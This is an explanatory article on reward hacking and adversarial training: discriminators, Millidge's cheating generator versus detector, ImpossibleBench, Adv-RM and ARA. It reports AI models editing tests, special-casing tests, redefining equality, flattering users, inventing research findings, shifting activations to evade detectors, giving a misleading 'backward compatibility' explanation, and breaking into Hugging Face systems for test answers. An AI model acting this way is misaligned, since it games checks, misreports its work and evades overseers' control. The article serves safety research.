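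Twelve experienced musicians then played with three systems without knowing which was which: GAPT, ReaLchords (an earlier reinforcement learning system) and a model trained only by imitation. With each one, they played a fixed melody, improvised with a change of key, and improvised while watching the upcoming chords. They rated how well the harmony matched, how quickly the system adapted and how much control they felt they had. GAPT had the highest average rating on all three questions. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for speed of adaptation and control but not for harmony. One musician said ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

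This part of the study shows that musicians liked the complete system, but not how much of that was due to the discriminator. ReaLchords also had less varied training data and lacked an objective term that encourages variety. The fairest comparison would have been GAPT without a discriminator, but the study tested that version only in the simulations.

The discriminator also depended on the other rewards. When Wu and colleagues removed the rule-based penalties but kept the discriminator, the policy began to produce invalid chord sequences that still scored well. When they doubled the discriminator's weight, the chords became more realistic but fit the melody less well, and the harmony score fell from 0.497 to 0.456.

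### When the discriminator relies on length

A discriminator can lower its loss by using any difference between the demonstrations and the policy's outputs, however trivial. When Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator full stories instead of descriptions, it relied heavily on story length. The policy responded by changing how much it wrote, and lengths swung widely during training. The policy also received lower rewards from the verifier than when the discriminator was given descriptions.

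*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) studies the problem with a discriminator simple enough to inspect. Its method, PARED, describes each response by eight numbers: ratings from another model for helpfulness and harmlessness, a breakdown of its topics, and its length. The discriminator is a weighted sum of these numbers, their squares and their products, converted into a probability. Apart from a KL penalty, the policy's only reward is the logarithm of this probability. GPT-5.1 wrote the 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children, and each audience had its own discriminator.

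In one experiment, the researchers trained the discriminators once and then froze them. Both had positive weights on response length and its square. During training, the policy's average response grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. Ignoring interactions between length and other features, that growth multiplies a discriminator's odds that a response is a demonstration by about eight for children and eleven for adults. By the end, the discriminators scored a randomly chosen response from the policy above a randomly chosen demonstration about 92% of the time.

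Retraining the discriminators during the run kept responses at about 648 tokens. Once the policy's responses are longer than the demonstrations, the discriminator can tell them apart by length, so it stops rewarding extra length. Wiliński and colleagues then measured how often an AI judge preferred each policy's responses to those of the original Qwen model. All the policies below began by imitating the demonstrations.

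| Features | Frozen discriminators | Retrained discriminators |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| All except length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

Retraining made a large difference when the discriminators could use length, but almost none otherwise. Removing length as a feature was about as effective as continuous retraining and much simpler, but it only worked because the researchers knew that length was the problem. Retraining can also deal with a shortcut that nobody has identified, as long as some feature reveals it.

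Bou and colleagues argue that contests of this kind can move past superficial cues without help. Once the policy matches the demonstrations in length and formatting, the discriminator has to find other differences between them. They tested this by using a discriminator as the only source of reward in tasks where they could check the answers separately. With a 32-billion-parameter discriminator and 4,000 training steps, the policy scored 0.878 on the number puzzle, at least as well as a policy trained on the verifier. With a 1.7-billion-parameter discriminator, it reached only 0.718. Damani and colleagues' policy had learned little without a verifier, but their discriminator was small and their run was short, so that result may not apply to larger discriminators and longer runs.

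Continued training also mattered in another experiment, in which Bou and colleagues had a policy write abstracts of scientific papers, using biomedical abstracts as the examples. When a fixed Claude Haiku model was the judge, 125 of the last 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. With a discriminator that kept learning, nearly all the abstracts were biomedical, and they stayed varied.

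### Choosing which features to compare

A developer can remove superficial cues before the discriminator receives the output, instead of waiting for them to fade. In VARL's reward, φ does this. For stories, Damani and colleagues asked a language model to describe each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality in a few sentences. For the puzzle, they gave the discriminator the two files without the reasoning. The formula for D stays the same, except that ρ and π now count all the outputs that share a description.

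Giving the discriminator less information can improve the result. When Wu and colleagues gave it the melody as well as the chords, diversity on the test melodies was 23.5, compared with 26.6 with the chords alone, and harmony was also lower. They suspect the extra detail let the discriminator memorise particular songs instead of learning what good accompaniments have in common.

However, the discriminator cannot penalise anything the features leave out. Two stories with the same description get the same score, even if one copies whole paragraphs from a published book. If the discriminator for the puzzle received only solution.py, it would have no direct evidence of a change to test.py. It already doesn't receive the policy's reasoning, so it cannot penalise a plan to cheat unless the plan leaves a trace in the files.

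Ho and Ermon describe a weakness in earlier methods that compared the policy and the expert on a fixed list of features. A policy can do as well as the expert on every listed feature and still behave differently, unless the list captures what the expert was trying to achieve. For one simulated four-legged body, two of these methods produced policies that did worse than choosing actions at random.

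When another model computes the features, the policy can fool that model too. PARED depends on a model's ratings of helpfulness, and VARL's descriptions include a model's judgement of whether a story is coherent. A discriminator limits the damage because it rewards typical values rather than extreme ones. If the demonstrations usually rate 8 out of 10 for helpfulness, the discriminator can easily recognise a policy whose responses all rate 10. After imitation training, the Qwen policy reached a win rate of 85.8% with PARED and 73.8% when Wiliński and colleagues rewarded the two ratings directly. With a Gemma model, PARED reached only 61.8% and direct reward reached 75.9%, so matching the demonstrations is not always the better choice.

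### Rewarding resemblance

Even with well-chosen features, a discriminator rewards a policy for resembling the demonstrations, including their faults. When the policy cheats 90% of the time, reducing the share of demonstrations that contain hacks from 10% to 1.2% lowers the score for cheating from 0.10 to about 0.013. If no demonstrations contain hacks, a perfect discriminator gives cheating a score of zero, however rarely the policy does it. But a developer can remove only the faults that somebody recognises. The demonstrations for both PARED and the number puzzle came from other AI models, and the policy would learn those models' less obvious habits along with their skills.

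An output can also resemble good work without being true. Bou and colleagues trained a policy to write abstracts for medical research grants, given only the titles. When biomedical researchers had to pick the generated abstract from a pair, they wrongly chose the real one 55% of the time. As training went on, the generated abstracts began to include preliminary findings that motivated the proposed experiments. The policy had no results to report, so it must have invented these findings. Real abstracts contain such findings, so a discriminator that cannot check them scores an abstract higher for including them, even when they are made up.

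A discriminator can also make the opposite error and penalise good work because it is unfamiliar. If no demonstration uses a certain method, ρ and the ideal score are both zero for that method, however well it works. When the rewards are multiplied, an original solution that passes every test gets zero reward. Real discriminators are less strict, because they generalise from similar cases and may not receive the feature that makes a solution unusual. Late in training, Bou and colleagues' discriminator could still tell the policy's puzzle solutions from the reference ones, possibly because many puzzles have several right answers and the policy had chosen different ones. The policy's accuracy still kept improving.

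The conflict is more direct in bug fixing. Programmers' fixes are mostly small, so VARL discourages rewriting a program even when its design is so bad that a rewrite would be better. A discriminator cannot distinguish a new and better method from a new hack by frequency, because both are common in the policy's outputs and rare in the demonstrations. Somebody has to examine the outputs that pass the verifier but get low scores from the discriminator, and add the good ones to the demonstrations.

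## Training a detector against a model rewarded for cheating

A discriminator that learns only from good work cannot tell a new hack from a new honest method. A detector also learns from examples of cheating. It needs many examples, preferably including hacks that the policy has not found yet. A developer can produce them by training a second model to cheat.

### Millidge's proposal

This is the remedy that Millidge proposed for simple hacks in April 2025. The developer starts with two copies of the model. One copy, the generator, learns to cheat, and the other learns to detect cheating:

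1. The developer collects problems that have honest solutions.
2. They alter the problems so that no honest attempt can succeed, for example by removing essential information from a programming task.
3. The generator attempts the altered problems and earns reward for passing without being caught.
4. The detector learns to tell the generator's outputs from the honest solutions.
5. The developer trains the real policy on ordinary problems and penalises it when the detector flags an output.

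Without the alteration in step 2, the generator could fool the detector by solving the problems honestly, and the detector would learn nothing about cheating.

Millidge expected the detector to win because it has far more to learn from. It can read the generator's internal activations, and training adjusts it using the exact derivatives of its error, while the generator gets only a reward for each attempt. The real policy is at an even greater disadvantage because it spends most of its training learning to do tasks and only occasionally receives a penalty from the detector. Its first attempts at cheating should be clumsy, so a detector that is ready before training begins should catch nearly all of them, making cheating harder than doing the work. Millidge argued that the method should also keep working as models improve, because the detector starts from the same weights as the policy.

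Millidge listed several ways the plan could fail. The generator or the detector may win every time, so that the other learns nothing, although developers have techniques for keeping them matched. The real policy may cheat in ways that the generator never tried. His remedy is to train the detector on cheating by early versions or branches of the real policy as well. Some hacks may be too easy to disguise for any detector to recognise, and some tasks have no honest solutions to learn from. The generator is also dangerous, because it is the most adversarial model the developer can build at that level of capability. The developer therefore needs secure containment before training it.

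Another weakness is that the plan pairs honest solutions to the original problems, which people may have written, with cheating solutions that a model wrote for altered problems. A detector could tell them apart by the model's style or the missing information, much as a discriminator can rely on length, and it would then flag honest work by the real policy. Developers can reduce this risk by including the model's own honest solutions and always giving the detector the original problem statement.

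### Tasks that only cheating can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) already provides the kind of task that the proposal needs. It alters two standard sets of programming problems, LiveCodeBench, which has short self-contained problems, and SWE-bench, which has bugs from real software projects. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the tests to contradict the written instructions. In one version, a single test requires a wrong answer, while the other version has two tests that require different answers to the same input. For SWE-bench, the researchers kept a task only if the known correct fix and the unchanged program both failed the new tests.

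Any output that passes must therefore have broken the instructions, so the developer gets a labelled example of cheating without anyone having to review it. Frontier models produced many such examples without being trained to cheat. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests contained one wrong answer, but only 2.9% of the equivalent LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test, redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded, or counted calls to a function so that it could return a different answer when given the same input again.

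A model can respond to an impossible task without cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and report a faulty task, GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory SWE-bench tests fell from 54% to 9%. Millidge's generator would therefore need a higher reward for cheating than for stopping.

A developer might want to train a detector because a model that is only prompted to act as one can miss much of the cheating. On the same transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, used as judges without extra training, caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench.

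The free labels identify only cheating that worked, so a failed attempt to cheat gets the same label as an honest failure. *hacktrace* (2026) measured the effect on detectors, using problems with editable tests. Detectors trained on success labels scored between 0.88 and 0.99 at recognising successful exploits, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For attempts to take a shortcut, their scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.65, so some of them rated attempted cheating as less suspicious than honest work. Detectors trained on labels for the behaviour itself scored at least 0.96. The gap was much smaller when the tests were read-only. If a policy can edit the tests, it is therefore worth recording every attempt to do so, including those that fail.

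### Attacking a judge to improve it

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to harden a judge, using people as the attackers. The researchers trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which a character gets hurt. Contractors wrote continuations containing injuries that the classifier accepted, and the researchers added these to its training data. They then used GPT-3 to paraphrase the successful attacks, and gave the contractors a tool that highlighted the words influencing the classifier and suggested replacements.

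After this training, contractors using the tool needed an average of 26 minutes to find a new failure, up from 13. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44. The remaining failures also tended to be less blatant. In one attack on the original classifier, a character said of an injured hand, "It's your only one!" The worst attack in a sample against the final version only implied that someone's father had died.

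The classifier was harder to break, but attackers could still break it. When the researchers attacked it themselves, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had, partly because they searched differently. So resistance to one group of attackers is weak evidence of resistance to another. Millidge has the same concern about the generator and the real policy. Ziegler and colleagues also tried to train a language model to attack the classifier, without success.

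Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, managed it with a method called Adv-RM. Their attacker is a policy that looks for outputs on which two reward models disagree. Let R₁ be the score from the reward model under attack and R₂ the score from another reward model, both adjusted to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If R₁ is above the average for the starting policy's answers to that prompt, the attacker earns

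R₁ − λR₂

and otherwise it earns much less. The researchers set λ between 8 and 12, so a low score from the second reward model counts for far more than a high score from the first. The table uses λ = 10.

| Output | R₁ | R₂ | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish that fools only the target | 1 | −2 | 21 |
| A fairly good answer | 1 | 1 | −9 |
| A hack that fools both reward models | 3 | 3 | −27 |

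Bukharin and colleagues kept the attacks on which the two reward models disagreed unusually strongly and paired each with an ordinary answer to the same prompt, marking the ordinary answer as better. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer worked. Nobody had to label the attacks, because the researchers assumed that an output is bad if the second reward model scores it far below the first.

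Human evaluators mostly agreed with that assumption. They judged between 79% and 100% of the attacks on three leading reward models successful, meaning that the reward model scored the worse answer higher. One reward model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to answers without punctuation. In experiments with real preference data, policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps with a hardened reward model as with an ordinary one. The whole process took about three times as much computing. In simulation, the gold reward peaked only slightly higher, and the main benefit was that it fell less after the peak.

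Adv-RM also helps explain why penalising disagreement during ordinary training works poorly. Disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold reward among the starting policy's outputs (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation among the attacks (−0.70). A developer can therefore use disagreement to find extreme failures, but not to rank ordinary answers.

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss outputs that every reward model overrates. The last row of the table suggests that training even drives the attacker away from these shared flaws, which an ensemble also misses, because such outputs earn it the least reward.

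### Adversarial Reward Auditing

Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA), which Beigi and colleagues introduced in February 2026, is the closest thing to a test of Millidge's proposal. It also trains a cheating model, the Hacker, against a detector, the Auditor. The Hacker is given ordinary prompts, rather than the impossible tasks Millidge proposed, and learns to exploit flaws in a fixed reward model.

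The Auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations for a response and outputs the probability A that the response is genuine. A reward model reduces thousands of activations to one score, so two responses with the same score can have quite different activations. Among high-scoring responses, genuine ones had an average score of 0.91 and exploits 0.89, so the score was almost useless for separating them. The Auditor gave the genuine responses an average probability of 0.89 and the exploits 0.21. GPT-4, using only the text, gave 0.78 and 0.34.

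In the first stage, the Hacker earns

R + λ log A

where R is the reward model's score and λ is 0.5. The Hacker therefore has to score well and look genuine. With R at 0.9, a response that the Auditor rates at 0.21 earns 0.12, while one rated at 0.89 earns 0.84. The Hacker updates five times for each update of the Auditor.

This formula doesn't require the Hacker to cheat, because an excellent honest answer also earns a high reward. Millidge's impossible tasks were meant to prevent this problem. When Beigi and colleagues instead rewarded the Hacker with the product of R and a power of A, it drifted towards ordinary good answers, and the share of verified exploits fell from 0.71 to 0.44. Even with the better formula, a sizeable minority of its outputs were not exploits.

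A filter therefore chooses which of the Hacker's responses to use as bad examples. It gives each response a score

S = (1 − C) · G

C measures how far the response's internal representation points in the direction that the reward model associates with better answers to that prompt. G measures how suspicious the response's high reward looks. A response with G = 0.9 scores 0.72 if C = 0.2, but only 0.09 if C = 0.9. The filter keeps high-scoring responses, which have a large reward that the usual signs of quality do not explain.

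The table compares ways of choosing the bad examples. The Auditor's ranking accuracy is the chance that it rates a random genuine response above a random exploit, averaged over three kinds of hacking.

| Bad examples | Auditor's ranking accuracy | Code gaming after training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 58% | 39.6% |
| The Hacker's responses, unfiltered | 74% | 27.9% |
| Filtered by G alone | 78% | 21.7% |
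| Filtered by S | 82% | 18.4% |
| Exploits verified by a task-specific measure | 80% | 19.8% |

To check whether the Auditor had simply learned to compute C, Beigi and colleagues assembled a test set in which genuine responses had low C and exploits had high C. The Auditor still ranked them correctly 79% of the time, whereas a detector based on C alone did worse than chance.

### How the gate changes the reward

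In the second stage, the researchers train the real policy on a gated reward:

gated reward = R · A^γ

The exponent γ sets how harshly the gate penalizes suspicious responses. Beigi and colleagues set it to 2 for sycophancy (agreeing with users whatever the facts) and for excessive length, and to 3 for code gaming (passing tests without solving the problem). The table shows what happens to three responses that each score 0.9.

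| γ | Honest answer, A = 0.89 | Honest answer that looks odd, A = 0.5 | Hack, A = 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

At γ = 2, the honest answer gets about 18 times as much reward as the hack. If failed attempts get nothing, honest work gets more reward on average as long as more than about 6% of honest attempts succeed. But unusual honest answers lose three-quarters of their reward. In the experiments, raising γ at first reduced hacking and improved the quality of the work, but beyond a certain point it also suppressed good answers.

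Multiplying also requires rewards that are never negative. If a bad response scored −2, a suspicious Auditor would bring its reward up towards zero.

The gate performed well on Beigi and colleagues' test of high-scoring responses. On average, genuine responses kept about 80% of their reward and exploits kept 5% to 7%. The Auditor misclassified 4% to 7% of the genuine responses and 5% to 9% of the exploits. Those error rates are too low to be consistent with ranking accuracies of 79% to 84% on the same examples, so the two measurements must come from different sets. The gate may make more mistakes on harder examples.

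### Results on sycophancy and code gaming

Beigi and colleagues compared ARA with other methods on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. One of those methods retrains the reward model on the Hacker's exploits and then uses it without an Auditor.

| Training method | Sycophancy | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Reward-model ensemble | 49.8% | 40.6% |
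| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's exploits | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| ARA | 36.4% | 18.4% |

The policy also became more helpful and solved more coding problems on the first attempt, so it did not avoid cheating by doing less. The researchers attribute ARA's lead over Adv-RM to the flaws that Adv-RM's two reward models share.

The fourth row helps separate the Hacker's contribution from the Auditor's. Training a reward model on the Hacker's exploits, instead of on Adv-RM's attacks, lowered sycophancy and code gaming by 4 or 5 points each. Adding the Auditor lowered sycophancy by another 7 points and code gaming by another 14. For code, most of the improvement over Adv-RM therefore came from the separate detector.

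Sycophancy ended up almost exactly where it had been before reinforcement learning, at 36.2%. Code gaming was well below its level after plain training but still more than four times the starting model's 4.2%.

ARA takes more computing and tuning than the simpler methods. In these experiments it took about 72 hours on eight graphics processors. It also needs access to the reward model's internal activations, so it can't be used with most commercial models.

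### Cheating spreads more easily than detection

Training a separate detector for every kind of hack would be impractical, so it matters whether a detector trained on some kinds recognises others. Beigi and colleagues trained Auditors on one kind of hacking and used them to gate training on the others. Models trained without an Auditor hacked slightly more in this experiment than in the main comparison.

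| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Average length in tokens | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Excessive length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

Sycophancy and length hacking are similar enough that an Auditor trained on one also works on the other. Auditors transferred poorly between code gaming and these two, in either direction, with a ranking accuracy of only 55% to 62%, not far above guessing. They still reduced hacking somewhat, but far less than an Auditor trained on the kind of hacking it was judging.

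The Hacker's tendency to cheat spread easily between code gaming and sycophancy. Training it on code gaming alone raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although it was never rewarded for flattery. Training it on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. A policy that learns one hack may therefore pick up others that its detector has not learned to recognise. The result also supports Millidge's warning about containment, since a model rewarded for one kind of cheating becomes less trustworthy in general.

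Training one Auditor on all three kinds reduces accuracy only slightly, but it only covers hacks that somebody thought to include. Detectors may also be less accurate on longer tasks. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined hacking examples from eleven public datasets and tested language models as detectors. The four strongest were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets in which models use tools over many steps. The datasets differed in their tasks, transcript lengths and kinds of cheating, so the comparison does not show which difference caused the drop. Even so, a developer who tests a detector on short answers should expect it to do worse on long tasks.

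### Is it safe to freeze the Auditor?

The Auditor learns during the contest with the Hacker and stays fixed while the real policy trains, so R · A^γ is a fixed function of the response, as a retrained reward model is. Beigi and colleagues argue that the policy can eventually find its way around a retrained reward model, whereas the Auditor keeps checking every response. But the policy could also find a hack that the Auditor rates highly. If the Auditor rates a hack at 0.8, the hack earns a reward of 0.58 at γ = 2. A policy whose honest attempts succeed half the time averages only 0.36 from them, so it would get more reward by cheating.

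Millidge expected the detector to keep working partly because the real policy would seldom receive feedback from it. But in ARA, the Auditor affects the reward for every response, so the policy has many opportunities to learn what the Auditor accepts.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) show how a fixed judge can fail under this pressure. They trained a small Qwen model on programming problems with tests that it could overwrite, and penalised it when a larger Qwen model judged that it had cheated. In most runs, the model still learned to cheat. In three runs that they examined more closely, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. Three other judges that had played no part in the training lost 30% to 34% on the same outputs. Judges that did about equally well before training differed in how well they held up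 during it, so their initial accuracy was a poor guide.

Some of the detectors in these experiments read the policy's activations, and the policy learned to change those activations to hide its cheating. It couldn't do this with ARA, because the Auditor reads the activations of a separate reward model whose weights the policy cannot affect. But the policies in these experiments first evaded detection by changing what they wrote, and the Auditor is still vulnerable to that.

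One result supports Millidge's approach. Wong and colleagues trained a detector on cheating from three earlier runs in the same environment. When they repeated those runs with the detector in place, the policy did not learn to hack in any of them. The detector also suppressed hacking in seven runs that presented the problems in a different order, but in those seven the policy's activations shifted in the direction that lowers the detector's score. The detector was therefore losing accuracy even though hacking had not taken hold.

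The alternative to freezing the judge is to keep updating it. *Cooper* (2025) compares the two approaches for reward models on mathematics problems. With a fixed reward model, accuracy dropped from 58% to below 52% at around step 120, while the reward climbed to nearly 1. When the researchers updated the reward model alongside the policy, accuracy did not collapse and finished at 58%. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) takes a similar approach, using the policy's changing internal states to adjust the reward model.

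Updating the Auditor in the second stage would be harder. During the first stage, the researchers can treat the Hacker's suspicious responses as bad examples because they trained it to exploit the reward model. The real policy produces a mixture of honest work and hacks, so somebody would have to label its responses. Millidge's suggestion of branching could avoid this problem. At intervals, the developer could copy the current policy, reward the copy for cheating, retrain the Auditor on the results and continue with the original. The Auditor would stay fixed only between these updates, and its examples would come from a model close to the one it judges. Until somebody tests this, developers can safely rely on a frozen Auditor only while fresh, labelled outputs from the policy show that it remains accurate.

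### Where knowledge of cheating comes from

In August 2026 Millidge returned to his proposal with an objection. He still expected adversarial training to be an important part of the solution, but thought it would probably work in the short term and fail as policies became better at optimising. This is because the policy can get more information than the detector. It can generate as many outputs as it likes and learn more from each score about what the detector accepts. The detector's knowledge of what counts as cheating ultimately comes from people, at least in difficult cases, and people can label only a limited number of outputs.

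Existing experiments give a sense of the imbalance. Wong and colleagues' policy received scores for about 102,000 outputs in a single run on the programming problems, while Ziegler and colleagues' contractors wrote about 6,400 training examples over an entire project.

This difficulty does not arise with image discriminators, because the developer always knows which images are real. Developers have no such record of which outputs are cheating. If the detector and the policy both learn to treat something as acceptable that people would reject, training them against each other will not correct the error.

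Impossible tasks partly answer the objection, because every pass can be labelled as cheating without human review. But this defines cheating narrowly, as passing tests that no honest solution could pass. It is little help in detecting flattery or invented research findings, because no test exists that would expose them.

In ARA's experiments, verified exploits made no better training examples than those the filter chose, so a shortage of labels did not limit the Auditor's performance. The filter still depends on human judgement, because the reward model was trained on human preference data. If the people who compared answers tended to prefer flattery, a flattering answer points in the preferred direction, and the filter is less likely to select it as a bad example. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that ARA may miss such failures.

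Millidge recognised that labels might also generalise well enough to make up for their scarcity. Quan and colleagues left out each of six sources of hacking examples in turn and trained detectors on the other five. Detection improved on the left-out source in five of the six cases. The weak transfer between code gaming and sycophancy is evidence against such generalisation.

Much cheating is so blatant that a detector can recognise it without new labels. Wong and colleagues recount that in 2026, agents running on an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to a security test. Millidge pointed out that any capable language model would have recognised this as wrong if asked. However, no such judgement reached the training process.

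His objection is strongest where honest work and cheating look alike. In one task, Zhong and colleagues instructed Claude Opus 4.1 to stop a program from relying on outdated setting names, but they altered a test so that it required the program to prefer an outdated name over its replacement. The model wrote code that passed the test and described this as backward compatibility, a common and respectable reason to keep old names working. The judge, Claude Opus 4, accepted the explanation. The researchers knew the explanation was wrong only because they had written the contradiction into the task themselves.

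## Keeping the two sides of adversarial training matched

Adversarial training works only while each side still has something to learn from the other. Each side's progress changes the other's task, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning, as Millidge points out in *Preliminary Thoughts On Reward Hacking* (2025), the environment does not try to beat the policy. Adversarial training can break down in three ways.

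### What breakdown looks like in the training curves

Either the judge or the policy can win outright. If the judge wins, it gives every attempt a score near zero, and the policy has nothing to learn from because it learns from differences between its outputs' scores. The judge's accuracy climbs to 100%, its loss falls almost to zero, and the policy's reward from the judge goes flat. If the policy wins, every output scores well and the judge's accuracy drops to about 50%. A discriminator's accuracy would also drop to about 50% if the policy matched the demonstrations perfectly, so the developer has to read some outputs or measure the gold reward to tell success from failure.

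Millidge expected the cheating model to lose his proposed contest, because it has to invent convincing answers to impossible questions. The detector would then look perfect, but it would have trained only on weak attacks.

The policy and the judge can also cycle. The policy switches to a trick that the judge doesn't detect, the judge learns to detect it, and the policy switches back. Rewards and accuracy then rise and fall repeatedly without lasting improvement. For example, story length swung up and down when Damani and colleagues gave their discriminator full stories.

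Forgetting is harder to see, because a judge that trains only on the policy's latest outputs can lose the ability to recognise older tricks while its accuracy on current outputs stays high. The developer can detect this decline only by also testing the judge on saved outputs from earlier in the run.

### Cycling in matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose a policy can use either of two hacks, editing the tests or writing the expected answers into its code, and the judge can look for only one at a time. The judge wins if it looks for the hack the policy used, and the policy wins if it looks for the other.

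Each round, the judge raises its attention to test edits by one percentage point for every point the policy's share of test edits was above 50% in the previous round, and lowers it by one for every point below. The policy adjusts in the opposite direction. It lowers its share of test edits by one point for every point the judge's attention to them was above 50% in the previous round, and raises it by one for every point below. Both percentages stay between 0% and 100%.

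| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's hacks that edit the tests | 60% | 60% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Judge's attention to test edits | 50% | 60% | 70% | 70% | 50% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Hacks caught | 50% | 52% | 50% | 42% | 50% | 82% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

The balanced outcome is 50% for both players. They start close to it, but each response overshoots. From round 6 the game repeats every eight rounds, with the judge catching everything in one round and nothing a few rounds later. Smaller steps only delay this. With steps a tenth as large, the distance from the balance point at first grows by 0.5% a round instead of 41%.

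A real judge, unlike this one, can learn to recognise both hacks, as long as examples of both stay in its training data.

### Four remedies and their settings

The published systems draw on four remedies, which a developer can apply in this order:

1. Warm up the judge. A new judge's scores are close to random, and a policy that trained on them at full speed would be chasing noise.
2. After the warm-up, update the judge only when the policy is fooling it. Otherwise freeze the judge and let the policy catch up.
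3. Store past outputs and mix them into the judge's training data, so that old tricks stay in view.
4. Score the policy with a slowly moving copy of the judge, so that the policy does not adapt to the judge's momentary quirks.

The table shows which remedies each system uses. GAPT is the music system, and VARL combines a discriminator with a verifier. In ARA, the settings apply to the contest between the Hacker and the Auditor, before the real policy starts training.

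| Remedy | GAPT | VARL | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 200 steps, one judge update per five policy updates | 20 steps in which only the judge trains | 200 steps, one judge update per five Hacker updates |
| When the judge updates afterwards | Policy's average reward from the judge exceeds 1.0 over three updates | Judge's accuracy on the latest batch is below 80% | Judge's average rating of recent Hacker outputs exceeds 0.5 |
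| Stored outputs | None | Half recent, half a random sample of all so far | 1,000 difficult examples |
| Slow copy | None | None | Keeps 99.5% of its old weights at each update |

All three systems hold back the judge and not the policy, because the judge usually learns faster.

GAPT's threshold of 1.0 is stricter than it looks, because the reward, −log(1 − D), reaches 1.0 only when D is about 0.63. The judge therefore stays frozen until it rates the policy's chords as more likely real than not. Wu and colleagues report 40 judge updates in the 200 warm-up steps and 27 in the remaining 800, or about one for every 30 policy updates. At the warm-up rate, those 800 steps would have included 160 judge updates. They also trained the judge towards targets slightly short of 0 and 1 (label smoothing), to reduce overfitting.

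VARL stores a random sample of policy outputs from the whole run. If every step contributed equally, about 15% of the policy outputs in the judge's training batches at step 100 would still come from the first 30 steps. ARA stores only suspicious responses that the Auditor still rates as genuine and, once the store is full, discards those that the Auditor now recognises easily. This concentrates training on the hardest cases, but the Auditor could later stop recognising the discarded examples.

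If the judge stops changing, ARA's slow copy takes about 138 updates to close half the gap between them. A slow copy would not stop the cycle in matching pennies, because the policy would still respond to the judge, only with older information, so the argument for using one depends on experiments.

### Which remedies matter

Only ARA's developers, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), tested these settings. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, they changed one setting at a time and then trained the real policy with the resulting Auditor. The table gives some of their results on programming problems.

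| Change | Code gaming | Problems solved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4% | 38.4% |
| No warm-up | 25.5% | 36.4% |
| Three Hacker updates per Auditor update | 24.1% | 37.1% |
| Ten Hacker updates per Auditor update | 22.2% | 37.8% |
| Update threshold of 0.4 | 22.8% | 36.9% |
| Update threshold of 0.7 | 21.0% | 37.6% |
| Store of 250 examples | 25.0% | 36.7% |
| Store of 2,000 examples | 18.1% | 38.0% |
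| Copy keeps 99% of its old weights | 21.5% | 37.4% |

Updating the Auditor too often or too rarely made cheating more common, as one would expect if the two sides need to be matched. The warm-up and the size of the store made the largest differences, though enlarging the store beyond 1,000 examples added almost nothing.

None of the changes caused a collapse. Even without a warm-up, the policy cheated at a lower rate than the 32.3% that Beigi and colleagues measured after retraining the reward model on the Hacker's exploits. But they never removed the store or the slow copy, so the results do not show that adversarial training needs either. They also do not report how noisy these comparisons are, so differences of a percentage point or less may be due to chance.

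The evidence for the other two schedules is indirect. Wu and colleagues varied the reward weights and the judge's input but not when the judge was updated. Their method also worked with a second reinforcement learning algorithm, where adding the discriminator raised the diversity score from 16.9 to 26.6. Damani and colleagues did not test their stability measures separately.

### When there are no true examples

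Training on real photographs keeps correcting an image discriminator, even when the adversarial training goes badly. GAPT uses songs for the same purpose, VARL uses demonstrations, and ARA uses preferred answers that the researchers checked against separate measures of success.

A judge that writes its own tests may have no outside reference to show what those tests miss. Suppose the task is to sort names while ignoring capital letters, and the judge writes tests that contain only lower-case names. The tests look sensible and the policy's program passes them, so neither model gets a training signal that the program mishandles capitals. Unlike the other failures, this one leaves the training curves looking healthy, so only a check from outside the adversarial training can reveal it.

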